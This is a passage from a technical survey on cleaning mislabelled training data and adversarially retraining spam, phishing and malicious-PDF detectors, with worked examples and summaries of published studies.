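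The researchers also tried the method on Amazon reviews, using logistic regression on text, which is closer to spam filtering. With a million training reviews, of which an estimated 24% had wrong ratings, cleaning raised accuracy from 84.4% to 90.1% after 50 rounds of training. But the error rate was high because they had combined reviews flagged by their own methods with a random sample of others, so the dataset contained unusually many of the errors these methods can find. The method also handled sarcasm poorly, because a model that only averages the words tends to classify a complaint written in cheerful words as praise.

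Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. Planted errors break this assumption, and so do blocklists that miss whole campaigns. If most pages from one campaign are labelled legitimate, a model trained on three quarters of them will also classify the rest as legitimate. Splitting the data by campaign or domain, so that similar pages stay in the same part, would make these errors easier to notice.

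In a phishing dataset, the examples flagged as possibly mislabelled will also include the other kind of weak sample, correctly labelled pages that are easy to disguise. Northcutt and colleagues remove flagged examples automatically, but doing so here could discard the most useful training examples.

Adversarial training can also help find wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted all the labels, but an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But if the researchers used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, so the misclassified images included only about an eighth of them. In other experiments, adversarially trained networks also failed to fit rare but correctly labelled images.

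### Tracing the influence of each example

Influence functions estimate how the detector would change without a particular training example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this idea from statistics to avoid retraining the model for every example. The influence of a training example z on the error for some other item t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

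Here L is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the recorded label. ∇L measures how the loss changes as the model's weights change, and H measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves as those weights change. Removing z changes the loss on t by about −I(z, t)/n, where n is the number of training examples.

To look for wrong labels, Koh and Liang calculate the influence of each example on itself. A large value means that the model would do much worse on the example if it weren't in the training data, so nothing else in the data supports its label. For logistic regression, the size of this self-influence is

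(1 − p)² · xᵀH⁻¹x,

where p is the probability of the recorded label and the second factor is large when the features x are unusual. Suppose an ordinary-looking page has p = 0.1 and a second factor of 2, while an unusual page has p = 0.6 and a second factor of 12. Their scores are 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 and 0.16 × 12 = 1.92. The unusual page ranks higher, although the model agrees with its label. This ordering suits a defender who wants to check the examples that affect the detector most, but it also brings rare, correctly labelled examples to the top.

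Koh and Liang tried this on the Enron1 spam collection, with 4,147 training emails and 1,035 test emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails, then simulated an analyst who inspects emails in order and corrects any wrong labels. Over 40 repetitions, the simulated analyst found the flipped labels faster and restored accuracy sooner when the emails were ordered by influence than when they were ordered by loss or at random. All the errors were random, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on errors planted deliberately.

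*Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) reports better results on the same task. Its method starts from wrong predictions on a small set of correctly labelled emails and looks for the training examples responsible. Koh and Liang's ordering doesn't need such a set, so part of the improvement may come from the extra information those emails provide.

Calculating H⁻¹ directly takes work that grows with the cube of the number of weights. With Koh and Liang's approximation, the work grows only in proportion to the number of weights times the number of examples, which makes it practical for neural networks. In a test on a network that had not finished training, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. However, the formula requires a loss that changes smoothly with the model's weights, so it doesn't work directly on random forests and other tree-based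 detectors. A defender could apply it to a logistic regression trained on the same data, but the examples that most affect the logistic regression may have less effect on the tree-based detector.

Self-influence also tends to miss errors that occur in groups. If 50 near-copies of a page share a wrong label, each has low self-influence, because removing one changes almost nothing when the model still learns the wrong label from the other 49. Koh and Liang describe the effect of larger groups as an open question, since their approximation depends on small changes to the model.

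The defender can use the same formula to connect wrong labels to evasion more directly, by taking a disguised page that passes as t and looking for the training examples that did most to make it pass. Koh and Liang did something similar with hospital records. They removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital soon after treatment, and the model began to misjudge other children. When they applied the formula to one wrong prediction, each of those four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. Nobody in these studies tried this on disguised spam or phishing pages. If the formula doesn't work for a detector, the defender could inspect the training pages labelled legitimate that lie closest to many successful disguises, since the digit experiments found such disguises near wrong labels.

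### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

A defender can also test the effect of an example by training with and without it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this method, called Reject On Negative Impact, for the popular open-source spam filter SpamBayes in their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. It excludes an email from training if adding it makes the filter clearly worse on other emails. To limit computation, the researchers used training sets of only 20 emails and test sets of 50. They repeated each test five times, so screening 10,000 emails this way still takes at least 50,000 short training runs.

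They designed the defence against the poisoning attack mentioned earlier, here using spam with tens of thousands of ordinary words. SpamBayes gives each word w the score

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w)),

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose a word appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails. Its score is 0. If an attacker adds 101 spam emails that all contain the word, the score rises to 0.83, before an adjustment that SpamBayes makes for rare words. In the experiments, 101 such emails, about 1% of the training data, made the filter block so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from it.

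Testing how these emails affect accuracy can expose them, whereas checking their labels would not, because they really are spam. Nelson and colleagues report that the method stopped some of their attacks. But it finds only examples that noticeably reduce accuracy. If a wrong label causes errors only in a region containing 0.1% of all email, the chance that any of 50 random test emails falls in that region is about 5%. Using five different test sets raises the chance to only 22%. The test would therefore usually miss a wrong label that lets attackers through but rarely affects ordinary mail.

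The defender can expose such errors by adding disguised attack samples to the test set. A training example then counts as harmful if it helps many of those samples evade the detector. This would require more computation, because the easiest disguise may change each time the detector does.

### Accuracy after cleaning and evasion after cleaning

Northcutt and colleagues, Paudice and colleagues, and Koh and Liang measured how cleaning affected accuracy on unaltered items, and two of the three also counted the errors found. Nelson and colleagues measured how much legitimate mail the filter still delivered. None of these researchers tried to evade the cleaned model. Sanyal and colleagues, and Paleka and Sanyal, attacked their models and compared training on correct labels with training on partly wrong ones, which shows what perfect cleaning could achieve. But they didn't test what happens when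 a method finds only some of the errors.

Cleaning that restores accuracy could still leave most of the gaps in a large dataset open. Consider again a region with 0.1% of the data and 1% wrong labels, and suppose a method finds 86% of the errors, regardless of where they are. With 100,000 training examples, the expected number of wrong labels in the region falls from 1 to 0.14, and the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 13%. With a million examples, the expected number falls from 10 to 1.4, and the chance of at least one is still 75%. The method would have to find 98.6% of the errors to bring that chance down to 13%.

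A defender with limited time for inspection should start with suspected errors that are labelled legitimate but lie among phishing pages, because correcting them can stop the detector from accepting similar phishing pages. To test whether evasion has become harder, the defender can measure, before and after cleaning, how much the same held-out attack samples must change to evade the detector. The defender can then compare the improvement with what retraining achieves after removing the same number of random examples.

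## Deciding whether to correct, remove, reweight or keep a weak sample

A training example can look suspicious for different reasons. Suppose three pages are labelled phishing, but a detector trained without them gives each only a 20% chance of being phishing. One is a credit union's real login page that a customer reported by mistake. Another is a phishing page on a hijacked university site, the only page of its kind in the data. The third is a copy of a bank's login page with a valid certificate, an old domain and reputable links.

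The credit union's page needs a new label. The university page is the detector's only example of that kind of attack, so the defender should keep it and look for more. The copy of the bank's page also has the right label, but its features may be so close to the real bank's that training on it achieves little. Deleting all three pages would throw away two useful examples, but the defender can't tell from the score of 20% which page is which.

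### Rare examples and wrong labels in robust training

Adversarially trained networks often fail to fit wrong labels, so a defender might hope to use them to find mislabelled samples. Sanyal and colleagues examined every training image that their robust networks misclassified. These networks had fitted none of the mislabelled images the researchers identified in MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas ordinarily trained networks had fitted them.

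But the robust networks also failed on unusual images with correct labels. The researchers took test images that a robust network got wrong and searched for similar training images that it also got wrong. They found pairs that looked almost the same but unlike the rest of their class. An ordinary network classified both images in each pair correctly. The researchers chose the pairs by hand, so the pairs show that the problem exists but not how common it is. More systematic evidence is that self-influence, which tends to be high for rare examples, was higher than average among the training images that only the robust network misclassified.

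Sanyal and colleagues think this partly explains why robust training lowers ordinary accuracy. In their tests, accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 95.25% with ordinary training to 92.77% with robust training against small alterations and 81.62% with robust training against larger ones. Accuracy on the training images also fell, from 99.98% to 97.23% and 86.03%.

The earlier number line, with phishing pages at 1, 2, 4 and 5 and a page labelled legitimate at 3, shows how this happens. If the defender adds copies of every page, each moved by up to 1 unit, some copies of the pages at 2 and 4 land on 3 with the label phishing. They outnumber the page already there, so the detector learns to block everything around 3. This is correct if the page at 3 is mislabelled phishing, but wrong if it is a rare kind of legitimate site.

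In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave wrong labels to 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. By the end of ordinary training, the network fitted the wrong labels just as well as the right ones, but under adversarial training it still fitted the right ones much better. They call this a smoothing effect. They also counted how many small steps an attack needed to change the network's prediction for each image. An image that flipped after one step was probably mislabelled, but rare images also tended to flip sooner than typical ones. A defender who deletes every sample that flips easily will therefore lose rare attacks along with the mislabelled samples.

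Nor does the filter catch every error, since the robust network in the MNIST experiment had fitted most of the random labels.

### A decision procedure

To separate the cases, the defender needs information that the detector doesn't have. The procedure below is inferred from the evidence so far, and these studies didn't test it.

The defender first checks the label. An analyst looks at the stored page, without seeing its recorded label or the detector's score, and decides whether it collects passwords under a false identity. The defender then compares the analyst's decision with a second source, such as the organisation named on the page, the hosting company, or another blocklist that doesn't copy its entries from the source of the original label.

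The second source matters because most suspects have correct labels. Suppose 80 of 1,000 suspect pages are mislabelled and the analyst is wrong 5% of the time. The analyst will contradict 76 of the wrong labels and 46 of the right ones, so 38% of the proposed corrections would create new errors. If the second source is also wrong 5% of the time, independently of the analyst, both will contradict about 72 wrong labels and only two right ones. The analyst and the second source will disagree on about 95 other pages.

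After settling the sample's label, the defender looks for items with the opposite label and the same or nearly the same features. If any exist, retraining can't fully solve the problem, and the defender needs a new feature. If none exist, the defender still needs to know how many similar items share the sample's label.

| Label after review | Close items with the opposite label | Similar items with the same label | Treatment |
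|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | any number | any number | correct the label, then check the page again |
| Unsettled | any number | any number | remove the page or reduce its weight |
| Right | some | any number | look for a new feature |
| Right | none | few | keep the page and collect more like it |
| Right | none | many | keep the page and add altered copies |

Of the three pages at the start, the defender relabels the credit union's page, keeps the university page while looking for more like it, and adds a new feature to handle the copy of the bank's page.

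Collecting more data can also help when review is inconclusive. Sanyal and colleagues note that rare kinds of example look like label errors in the training data but appear again in the test data. If more login forms turn up on several hijacked university sites over the next month, and other sources confirm that they are phishing, the original page was probably labeled correctly. If nothing similar turns up, the label remains uncertain, because a rare attack may take longer than a month to recur.

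Confirmed rare examples are worth keeping even if they lower the detector's average score slightly. According to Xiong and colleagues, altered items that fool a model commonly lie in regions with little training data. Deleting the only example from such a region leaves the model with no training data there.

For labels that remain uncertain, *Combining Adversaries with Antiadversaries in Training* suggests altering probably mislabelled examples instead of removing them. The alteration goes in the opposite direction from an attack, to reduce the examples' harmful influence on training.

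### Removing examples by adversarial pruning

Reviewing every conflict takes time, so a defender may want to remove some automatically. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2019) proposes a method called adversarial pruning. The defender chooses a distance r within which an attacker's changes should not alter the classification, then trains on the largest possible subset of the training data in which examples with opposite labels are at least 2r apart. The 2r gap leaves room for a boundary halfway between the classes, at least r from each.

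Suppose r = 0.5 and the pages lie on a line, with harmless pages at 0, 1 and 2.1 and phishing pages at 1.5, 2.4 and 4. Pages with opposite labels must be at least 1 apart, but three pairs are too close: 1 and 1.5, 1.5 and 2.1, and 2.1 and 2.4. The defender connects each of these pairs with an edge, then removes the smallest set of pages that leaves no edges, called a minimum vertex cover. The first and third pairs have no page in common, so the defender must remove at least one page from each, or at least two in total.

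Removing any one of three pairs of pages works. The table shows the result for a detector that gives each new page the label of its nearest training page.

| Pages removed | Harmless pages kept | Phishing pages kept | Boundary | Distance the phishing page at 4 must move to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 1, 2.1 | 1.5, 2.4, 4 | 1.25, 1.8, 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 and 2.1 | 0 | 1.5, 2.4, 4 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
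| 1.5 and 2.1 | 0, 1 | 2.4, 4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 and 2.4 | 0, 1, 2.1 | 4 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

All three removals satisfy the rule, and the method gives no reason to prefer one. Two of them delete the page at 1.5. If that page is a skilful imitation of a harmless page, the detector then passes it without any disguise. Removing the pages at 1.5 and 2.4 also makes the page at 4 easier to disguise than it was before pruning. If the pages at 1 and 2.1 are legitimate sites, the removal that looks best for security causes two false alarms.

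A defender can improve on this by giving each page a removal penalty. If an analyst has confirmed that the page at 1.5 is phishing, its penalty might be 10 while every other page's is 1. Removing the pages at 1 and 2.1 then gives a total penalty of 2, and each alternative gives 11. Finding the minimum total is still fast with two classes, but finding it exactly becomes impractical for large datasets with three or more. The unweighted two-class version takes roughly m√n steps for n examples and m edges.

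Yang and colleagues justify pruning by working out the best detector for a defender who knows exactly how common every kind of item is. They count an item as a success only if the detector classifies it correctly and no change smaller than r alters the verdict. In the best detector, successes from different classes are at least 2r apart, and pruning applies the same rule to the training data. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) claims to prove that nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers trained on pruned data approach this ideal as the data grows.

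Even the ideal detector can miss phishing attacks. If a kind of attack makes up 2% of all items and lies within 2r of a kind of harmless page that makes up 5%, the detector may classify the attack as harmless to avoid errors on the larger group. Attackers who notice can then send only that kind of attack.

Yang and colleagues compared pruning with one round of adversarial retraining on nine datasets, none of which contained spam or phishing. They scaled features to between 0 and 1, measured distance by the largest change to any one feature, and set r to 0.3. Their score is the average change needed to fool the defended classifier divided by the average for the undefended one, so a score above 1 is an improvement. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the nine datasets.

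| Classifier | One round of retraining | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.61–1.05 | 1.19–4.69 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 0.68–1.06 | 1.13–3.31 |
| Decision tree | 0.85–2.36 | 1.19–4.51 |
| Random forest | 0.87–1.19 | 1.04–3.59 |

Pruning helped in every case, including random forests, which several of the phishing and spam studies used. The evidence is strongest for the single nearest neighbour and the decision tree, because the researchers could compute the smallest change that evades those classifiers. For random forests they used an approximate search, and on three of the nine datasets an existing black-box attack had found smaller changes against the undefended forest than this search did. The score also covers only test items that the classifier gets right, so if pruning deletes a rare attack and the detector starts to miss it, the score doesn't reflect the loss.

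Phishing features cause a further problem for pruning. If every feature is 0 or 1 and distance means the largest single change, any two pages with different features are exactly 1 apart. With 2r below 1, pruning removes samples only where pages with identical features have different labels. With 2r above 1, every phishing page conflicts with every legitimate one, so even the smallest removal that resolves the conflicts deletes an entire class. Yang and colleagues avoid this by first converting such features into a smaller set of continuous ones. A defender could also measure distance by the attacker's effort, as in the clustering example, and r would then be an amount of effort.

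### Reweighting by ease of attack

Reweighting keeps every example but changes how much each one counts in training. A weight of 3 has roughly the same effect as including an example three times. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) bases the weights on how easily an attack changes the classifier's prediction for each example.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a network has limited capacity, and that adversarial training uses a lot of it because the network has to fit the area around each example as well as the example itself. In their tests, networks large enough to fit all the unaltered training images still failed to fit the altered ones after 100 rounds of training. Later in training, most images are already hard to attack and the network learns little more from them, so Zhang and colleagues give more weight to the images that are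 still easy to attack.

The attack takes up to K small steps, and κ is the number of steps during which the verdict is still correct. One of their formulas for the weight is

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

where tanh is a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1 and λ sets how evenly the weights spread. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an example that the network already misclassifies has κ = 0 and gets a weight of almost exactly 1. The weight is 0.88 at κ = 4, 0.12 at κ = 6 and 0.002 at κ = 8. The researchers use equal weights for the early rounds, when the boundary is still too rough for κ to mean much.

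The network often misclassifies a mislabelled example, so that example tends to get the largest weight. Suppose a batch of 100 examples has one mislabelled example with a step count κ of 0, nine correct ones with κ = 4 and 90 with κ = 8. The weights add up to about 9.15, and the mislabelled example accounts for 11% of the total instead of 1%. Zhang and colleagues mention that outliers far on the wrong side of the boundary could be discarded, but they do not take outliers into account. Zhu and colleagues, who include all six researchers who developed this method, treat a very low step count as a sign of a wrong label. A low step count can be used both to increase an example's weight and to flag a wrong label only if someone has checked the labels before the weighting starts.

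The first results on CIFAR-10 looked good. At the best point during training, accuracy against a standard 20-step attack was 51.96% with plain adversarial training and 57.81% with reweighting, while accuracy on unaltered images was only about one percentage point lower with reweighting. By the end of training, accuracy against the attack was 46.73% with plain adversarial training and 53.76% with reweighting.

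When Hitaj, Masi and colleagues changed the attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), the reweighted network's accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. The lowest accuracy they report for plain adversarial training on the same kind of test was 46.73%. They concluded that reweighting had created a false sense of security, although it still gave some protection.

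In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested the method with AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. Three of these researchers had also worked on the original method. They also tested TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the classifier's predictions for an image and its altered copy. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

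| Training method | Larger network, 100-step attack | Larger network, AutoAttack | Smaller network, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 49.43% | 48.46% | 44.90% |
| Weighted by step count | 58.74% | 40.30% | 33.35% |
| Weighted by margin | 58.86% | 47.10% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 54.88% | 53.40% | 48.10% |
| TRADES weighted by margin | 57.40% | 53.90% | 50.60% |

Both weighted versions of plain adversarial training did worse than the unweighted version under AutoAttack, but a defender who ran only the 100-step attack would have picked one of the weighted versions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work equally well against every attack.

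Wang and colleagues blame the step count itself, which takes only a few whole-number values and depends on the route the attack follows. In one case, a standard attack failed to change the classifier's prediction for an image in 50 steps, while a better search succeeded after about 15. They instead use the margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong one. They calculate it on each sample's altered copy and give more weight to samples with smaller margins.

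The margin raised TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than 2 points. For a detector with two classes, the margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct label. It therefore ranks attack samples in the same order as Liu and colleagues' uncertainty score when both use the same copies. A defender can't expect it to separate wrong labels from skilful imitations any better than confidence does.

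If a defender uses weights at all, it seems wise to limit them. If the ten easiest examples in the batch have a weight of 2 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.5, the mislabelled example among the ten would account for about 3% of the total weight. The defender should also compare the result with equal weights under several attacks, including at least one that wasn't used to choose the weights.

### Hard examples and overfitting

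In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test items often peaks and then declines, even as the network keeps improving on its training data. Researchers call this robust overfitting. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the accuracy of plain adversarial training against the 20-step attack fell 5.2 percentage points from its peak by the end of training.

They say the many easy examples crowd out the few hard ones, and they present reweighting as a remedy. But in their own results for the large network, reweighting helped little. The reweighted network lost 4.1 points against the 20-step attack and 5.3 points against a stronger version with several restarts, compared with 5.2 points for plain training against the stronger version.

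Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, offer an opposing explanation. An altered copy inherits the label of its original but may be more ambiguous. If a picture of a cat now looks 10% like a dog, the label "cat" is no longer entirely right. Across many such copies, the effect is like having at least 10% of the labels wrong. In their analysis, this hidden label noise grows with the size of the alteration and shrinks as data quality rises, where data quality is the average probability that the recorded label is correct given what the image shows.

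The researchers tested this on subsets of CIFAR-10. They used several models together to rate how confidently each image's label could be predicted, then trained on the highest-rated images. Robust overfitting faded with these clearer images. In another test, they used an attack to alter 5,000 training images once, then trained an ordinary network on them. It overfitted strongly when the alterations were large. Even larger random noise did not cause overfitting, so the change in what the images seemed to show probably mattered more than the size of the change.

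These findings suggest that giving the hardest examples the most weight is risky, but they don't justify deleting those examples. Selecting only confidently predicted images removes mislabeled, ambiguous and rare images together, so the experiment can't show which of the three caused the overfitting. Reducing overfitting also may not improve protection, because a network trained only on clear examples may never learn to recognize unusual attacks.

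Label noise may not always be harmful. *NoiLin* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) even suggests that trainers consider adding some on purpose. Leaving a known error in security data is different, because the error may protect one particular group of phishing pages from detection.

A phishing page with a new certificate is still phishing, so its inherited label is correct in problem space. But the detector uses only the page's features. If most pages with the altered features are legitimate, the "phishing" label acts like a wrong label during training.

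### When the features are identical

In the extreme case, an attack sample has exactly the same features as a harmless page, so the classifier gives both pages the same score and, at any threshold, the same verdict. Retraining can change the verdict, but only for both pages at once.

Suppose 100 pages have identical features, and 30 of them are phishing. A detector that uses only these features must treat all 100 alike, so it either misses 30 phishing pages or blocks 70 legitimate ones. Tripling the weight of the phishing pages makes them count as 90 against 70, which may switch the detector from the first error to the second. Adding altered copies of the phishing pages that keep these features has the same effect. Removing the 30 phishing pages from the training data makes the detector look more consistent, but attackers can still send such pages.

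Until the defender finds a way to separate the pages, the best verdict depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Blocking the pages prevents 30 misses but causes 70 false alarms, so it makes sense if a miss is more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as harmful as a false alarm. The defender could also send these pages to an analyst.

Adding a feature can lead to fewer errors than either verdict. The defender might record whether a page shows a bank's logo on a domain that the bank doesn't own. If this is true of 28 of the 30 phishing pages and one of the 70 legitimate ones, blocking only those pages leaves two misses and one false alarm. But attackers will try to change the new feature too. If they can avoid the check by slightly altering the logo, the phishing pages will soon have the same features as the legitimate ones again. So before relying on a feature, the defender should estimate how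 much effort attackers would need to change it.

Pages with nearly identical features cause a milder form of the same problem. In the pruning example, a detector can classify the harmless page at 1 and the phishing page at 1.5 correctly by putting the boundary between them. But it can't keep both classifications stable against changes of up to 0.5, because the pages are only 0.5 apart. If both labels are right, pruning can protect only one of the pages, while a feature that moves them further apart could protect both.

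## Retraining on altered copies of attack samples

Adding one batch of altered copies of a confirmed attack sample to the training data is rarely enough, because retraining changes which disguises evade the classifier.

Suppose the attacker in the earlier false bank page example will put up to 4 units of effort into the page. That is enough for two quick edits but not for an older domain or more traffic. The weights after each round of training are invented.

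| Round | Weights (certificate, links, form, age, traffic) | Disguise that passes within 4 units | Score of the disguised page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | valid certificate | +1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 2 | valid certificate and respectable links | +3 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | none | −5 at best |

After the first round, the defender adds a copy with a valid certificate, labelled phishing. The retrained detector catches that copy but misses one that also has respectable links. The detector starts relying on features the attacker can't afford to change only after the defender adds this second copy. The first retraining raises the evasion cost from 2 to 4, and the second raises it to 10.

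### Attack, retrain, repeat

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turn this into a general procedure:

1. Train the detector on the original data.
2. For every malicious training sample, search for the attacker's best disguise against the current detector.
3. Add each disguise that passes and is not already in the data, labelled malicious.
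4. Train again and return to step 2, until no new disguises appear.

The procedure works with any type of detector, since it only needs a way to train the detector and a way to attack it. The procedure must eventually stop if the features allow only a finite number of combinations. In the experiments, it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker picks the version x′ of a sample x that minimizes

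f(x′) + c(x′, x),

where f is the detector's score, positive for malicious items, and c is the cost of the change. The attacker therefore goes further past the boundary if doing so is cheap. If the detector would still flag the best version, the attacker keeps the original.

Every malicious sample serves as a seed here, whether or not it is weak. Li and colleagues also tried clustering the malicious samples and attacking only the cluster centres, which shortened the running time and left accuracy about the same. But the centres are typical samples, so the test doesn't show what happens when the defender picks the weak ones.

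### What the guarantee covers

Li and colleagues measure how badly a detector does under attack by

R(β) = Σ ℓ(β, x) over harmless x + Σ ℓ(β, A(β, x)) over malicious x + penalty(β).

β is the detector's weights, ℓ is the loss on one item, and A(β, x) is the version of x that the attacker chooses against this detector. The penalty discourages large weights. Minimizing R directly is hard because every change to β also changes the attacker's choices.

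Retraining minimizes an easier quantity, T(β), which is the ordinary training loss on the original data and all the added copies. When the procedure stops, the attacker's best version of every malicious sample is already among the training data. T therefore includes every loss that R includes, plus those on the other copies, and since losses are never negative,

T(β) ≥ R(β) ≥ min R.

A low training loss at the end thus guarantees a low loss under attack, at least on the training samples.

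The bound can be loose. If the data contain five versions of a page, each with a loss of 0.1, the page adds 0.5 to T but only 0.1 to R. Li and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the defender removes or reweights copies to restore the original balance between malicious and harmless items. The guarantee also requires attacking every malicious sample. A defender who uses only weak samples as seeds has no guarantee for the others, some of which may have become easy to disguise during retraining.

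For many detectors, finding the best disguise exactly would take too long. Li and colleagues use a search that picks a feature at random, gives it the value that helps the attacker most, and continues until the improvement stalls. Because this search can get stuck, they restart it from several random points. Suppose it still fails to find the best disguise with probability q for each of B malicious samples. If R counts errors, the guarantee weakens to min R ≤ T + δ, with probability at least 1 − p, where

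δ = Bq + (√(ln²p − 8Bq·ln p) − ln p) / 2.

With 1,000 malicious samples and p = 0.05, a failure rate q of 1% adds about 19 possible errors to the bound, and a rate of 10% adds about 126. In their tests, q fell quickly as the number of restarts grew. But a defender can measure q only where the best disguise is known, and a search that works well against the first detector may work less well against the retrained one. Training would then stop because the search had missed better disguises.

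### Results on spam

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on the Enron emails. In a first test with 30 yes-or-no features, retraining reached nearly the same F1 score as an older method that minimizes the loss under attack directly, and it took much less time. The older method can't handle more than about 30 features, so in the main test, which used the frequencies of 2,000 words, they compared retrained detectors only with ordinary ones.

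When changes were easy for the attacker, ordinary logistic regression and a linear support vector machine did badly, while an ordinary neural network did better. After retraining, all three kept very high accuracy, precision and recall almost regardless of how easy the changes were. But when the features recorded only whether each word appeared, the ordinary neural network was the easiest of the three to fool.

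The retrained detectors did about as well as ordinary ones on unaltered handwritten digits, and sometimes better. For email, the high precision under attack suggests few false alarms, but it does not show how much legitimate mail a filter would block at a given threshold.

In an earlier experiment, volunteers tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter, and researchers built a model of how they went about it. Li and colleagues used this model to make the altered copies for retraining, then tested the retrained filter on the volunteers' actual attempts. It caught clearly more of them than the ordinary filter did. The volunteers were much less successful than the automated search, so a defender who prepares for the automated search may be preparing for more than most spammers can do. These findings are uncertain because the experiment used only ten emails.

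### Real files and altered feature lists

The automated search changed word frequencies without writing any emails. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested whether retraining on copies made this way protects against attacks that alter real files. They used detectors of malicious PDF files, mainly SL2013. Each of its 6,087 yes-or-no features records whether a file's internal structure contains a particular path.

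The training data contained 5,586 malicious and 4,476 harmless files. The researchers picked 40 seeds at random from 400 malicious training files whose behaviour was easy to confirm, and kept 100 similar files for testing. They altered real files with EvadeML, an automated tool that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF. It runs each new version in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that the file still behaves maliciously.

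The researchers retrained one copy of SL2013 on the files that EvadeML produced from the 40 seeds. After ten rounds, EvadeML could no longer disguise any of the seeds. They retrained another copy on altered feature lists, using the search from Li and colleagues' study, which could change any of the 6,087 features. They then ran a new EvadeML attack against each detector, using the 100 test files. The original SL2013 withstood the attack on 16% of the files, compared with 62% for the copy retrained on feature lists and 96% for the copy retrained on real files.

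The feature-list search did worse because it made the wrong kinds of change, not because it had fewer seeds. It apparently started from every malicious training file, while the EvadeML retraining started from only 40. The search could remove the code that makes a file malicious, which a real attacker has to keep. If such a copy enters the training data with a malicious label, the detector learns that files without attack code are dangerous, and the code becomes less useful as a clue. The search also avoided large changes because it penalized each changed feature, even though an attacker can easily insert many harmless objects into a PDF.

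Tong and colleagues tested this explanation by looking for conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the attack. SL2013 had eight, including some that record where a file contains JavaScript, which many malicious PDFs use to launch the attack. They then repeated the feature-list retraining without letting the search change these eight. The table gives the share of test files on which EvadeML failed. Hidost is a newer version of SL2013, and PDFRate uses a file's content and description instead of its structure.

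| Detector | Before retraining | Real files | Feature lists | Feature lists, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | not tested |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Holding eight of 6,087 features constant closed most of the gap for SL2013, and holding seven of 961 constant closed all of it for Hidost. PDFRate had no gap, so altered feature lists are not always inferior. Converting PDFRate's numeric features to binary ones stopped EvadeML without any retraining.

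The detectors retrained on real files did much worse against other attacks. Most of them caught nothing from MalGAN, which adds features found in harmless files, while the versions retrained with conserved features held constant caught everything. Another attack exploited a flaw in how the software computed PDFRate's features. The numerical PDFRate retrained on real files caught 30% of the attack's files, and the one retrained on feature lists caught all of them. The 96% for SL2013 therefore measures protection only against the tool that supplied the training copies.

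For spam, Tong and colleagues suggest that a link or an attachment could be a conserved feature. On many phishing pages, a form that collects passwords could be one. But the defender has to check that attackers have no substitute. A detector that used only the conserved features withstood EvadeML completely, but another attack got a fair number of files past such detectors by putting JavaScript in places the features didn't cover. A phisher can replace a password form with a telephone number, and training on copies that keep the form will not prepare the detector for that.

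### Synthetic phishing samples

A defender can also train a model to produce new samples instead of altering existing ones. In a 2023 study, Shirazi and colleagues did this with two kinds of generative model on ten public phishing datasets. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces samples while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. An adversarial autoencoder learns to compress each sample into a short code and rebuild the sample from it. During training, a second network pushes the codes towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that decoding a random code from that distribution yields a new sample.

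The researchers trained separate models for phishing and legitimate sites and used them to generate 10,000 samples of each for every dataset. The phishing models learned from all the phishing samples rather than a selection of weak ones, so they would tend to produce common kinds of phishing more often than rare ones.

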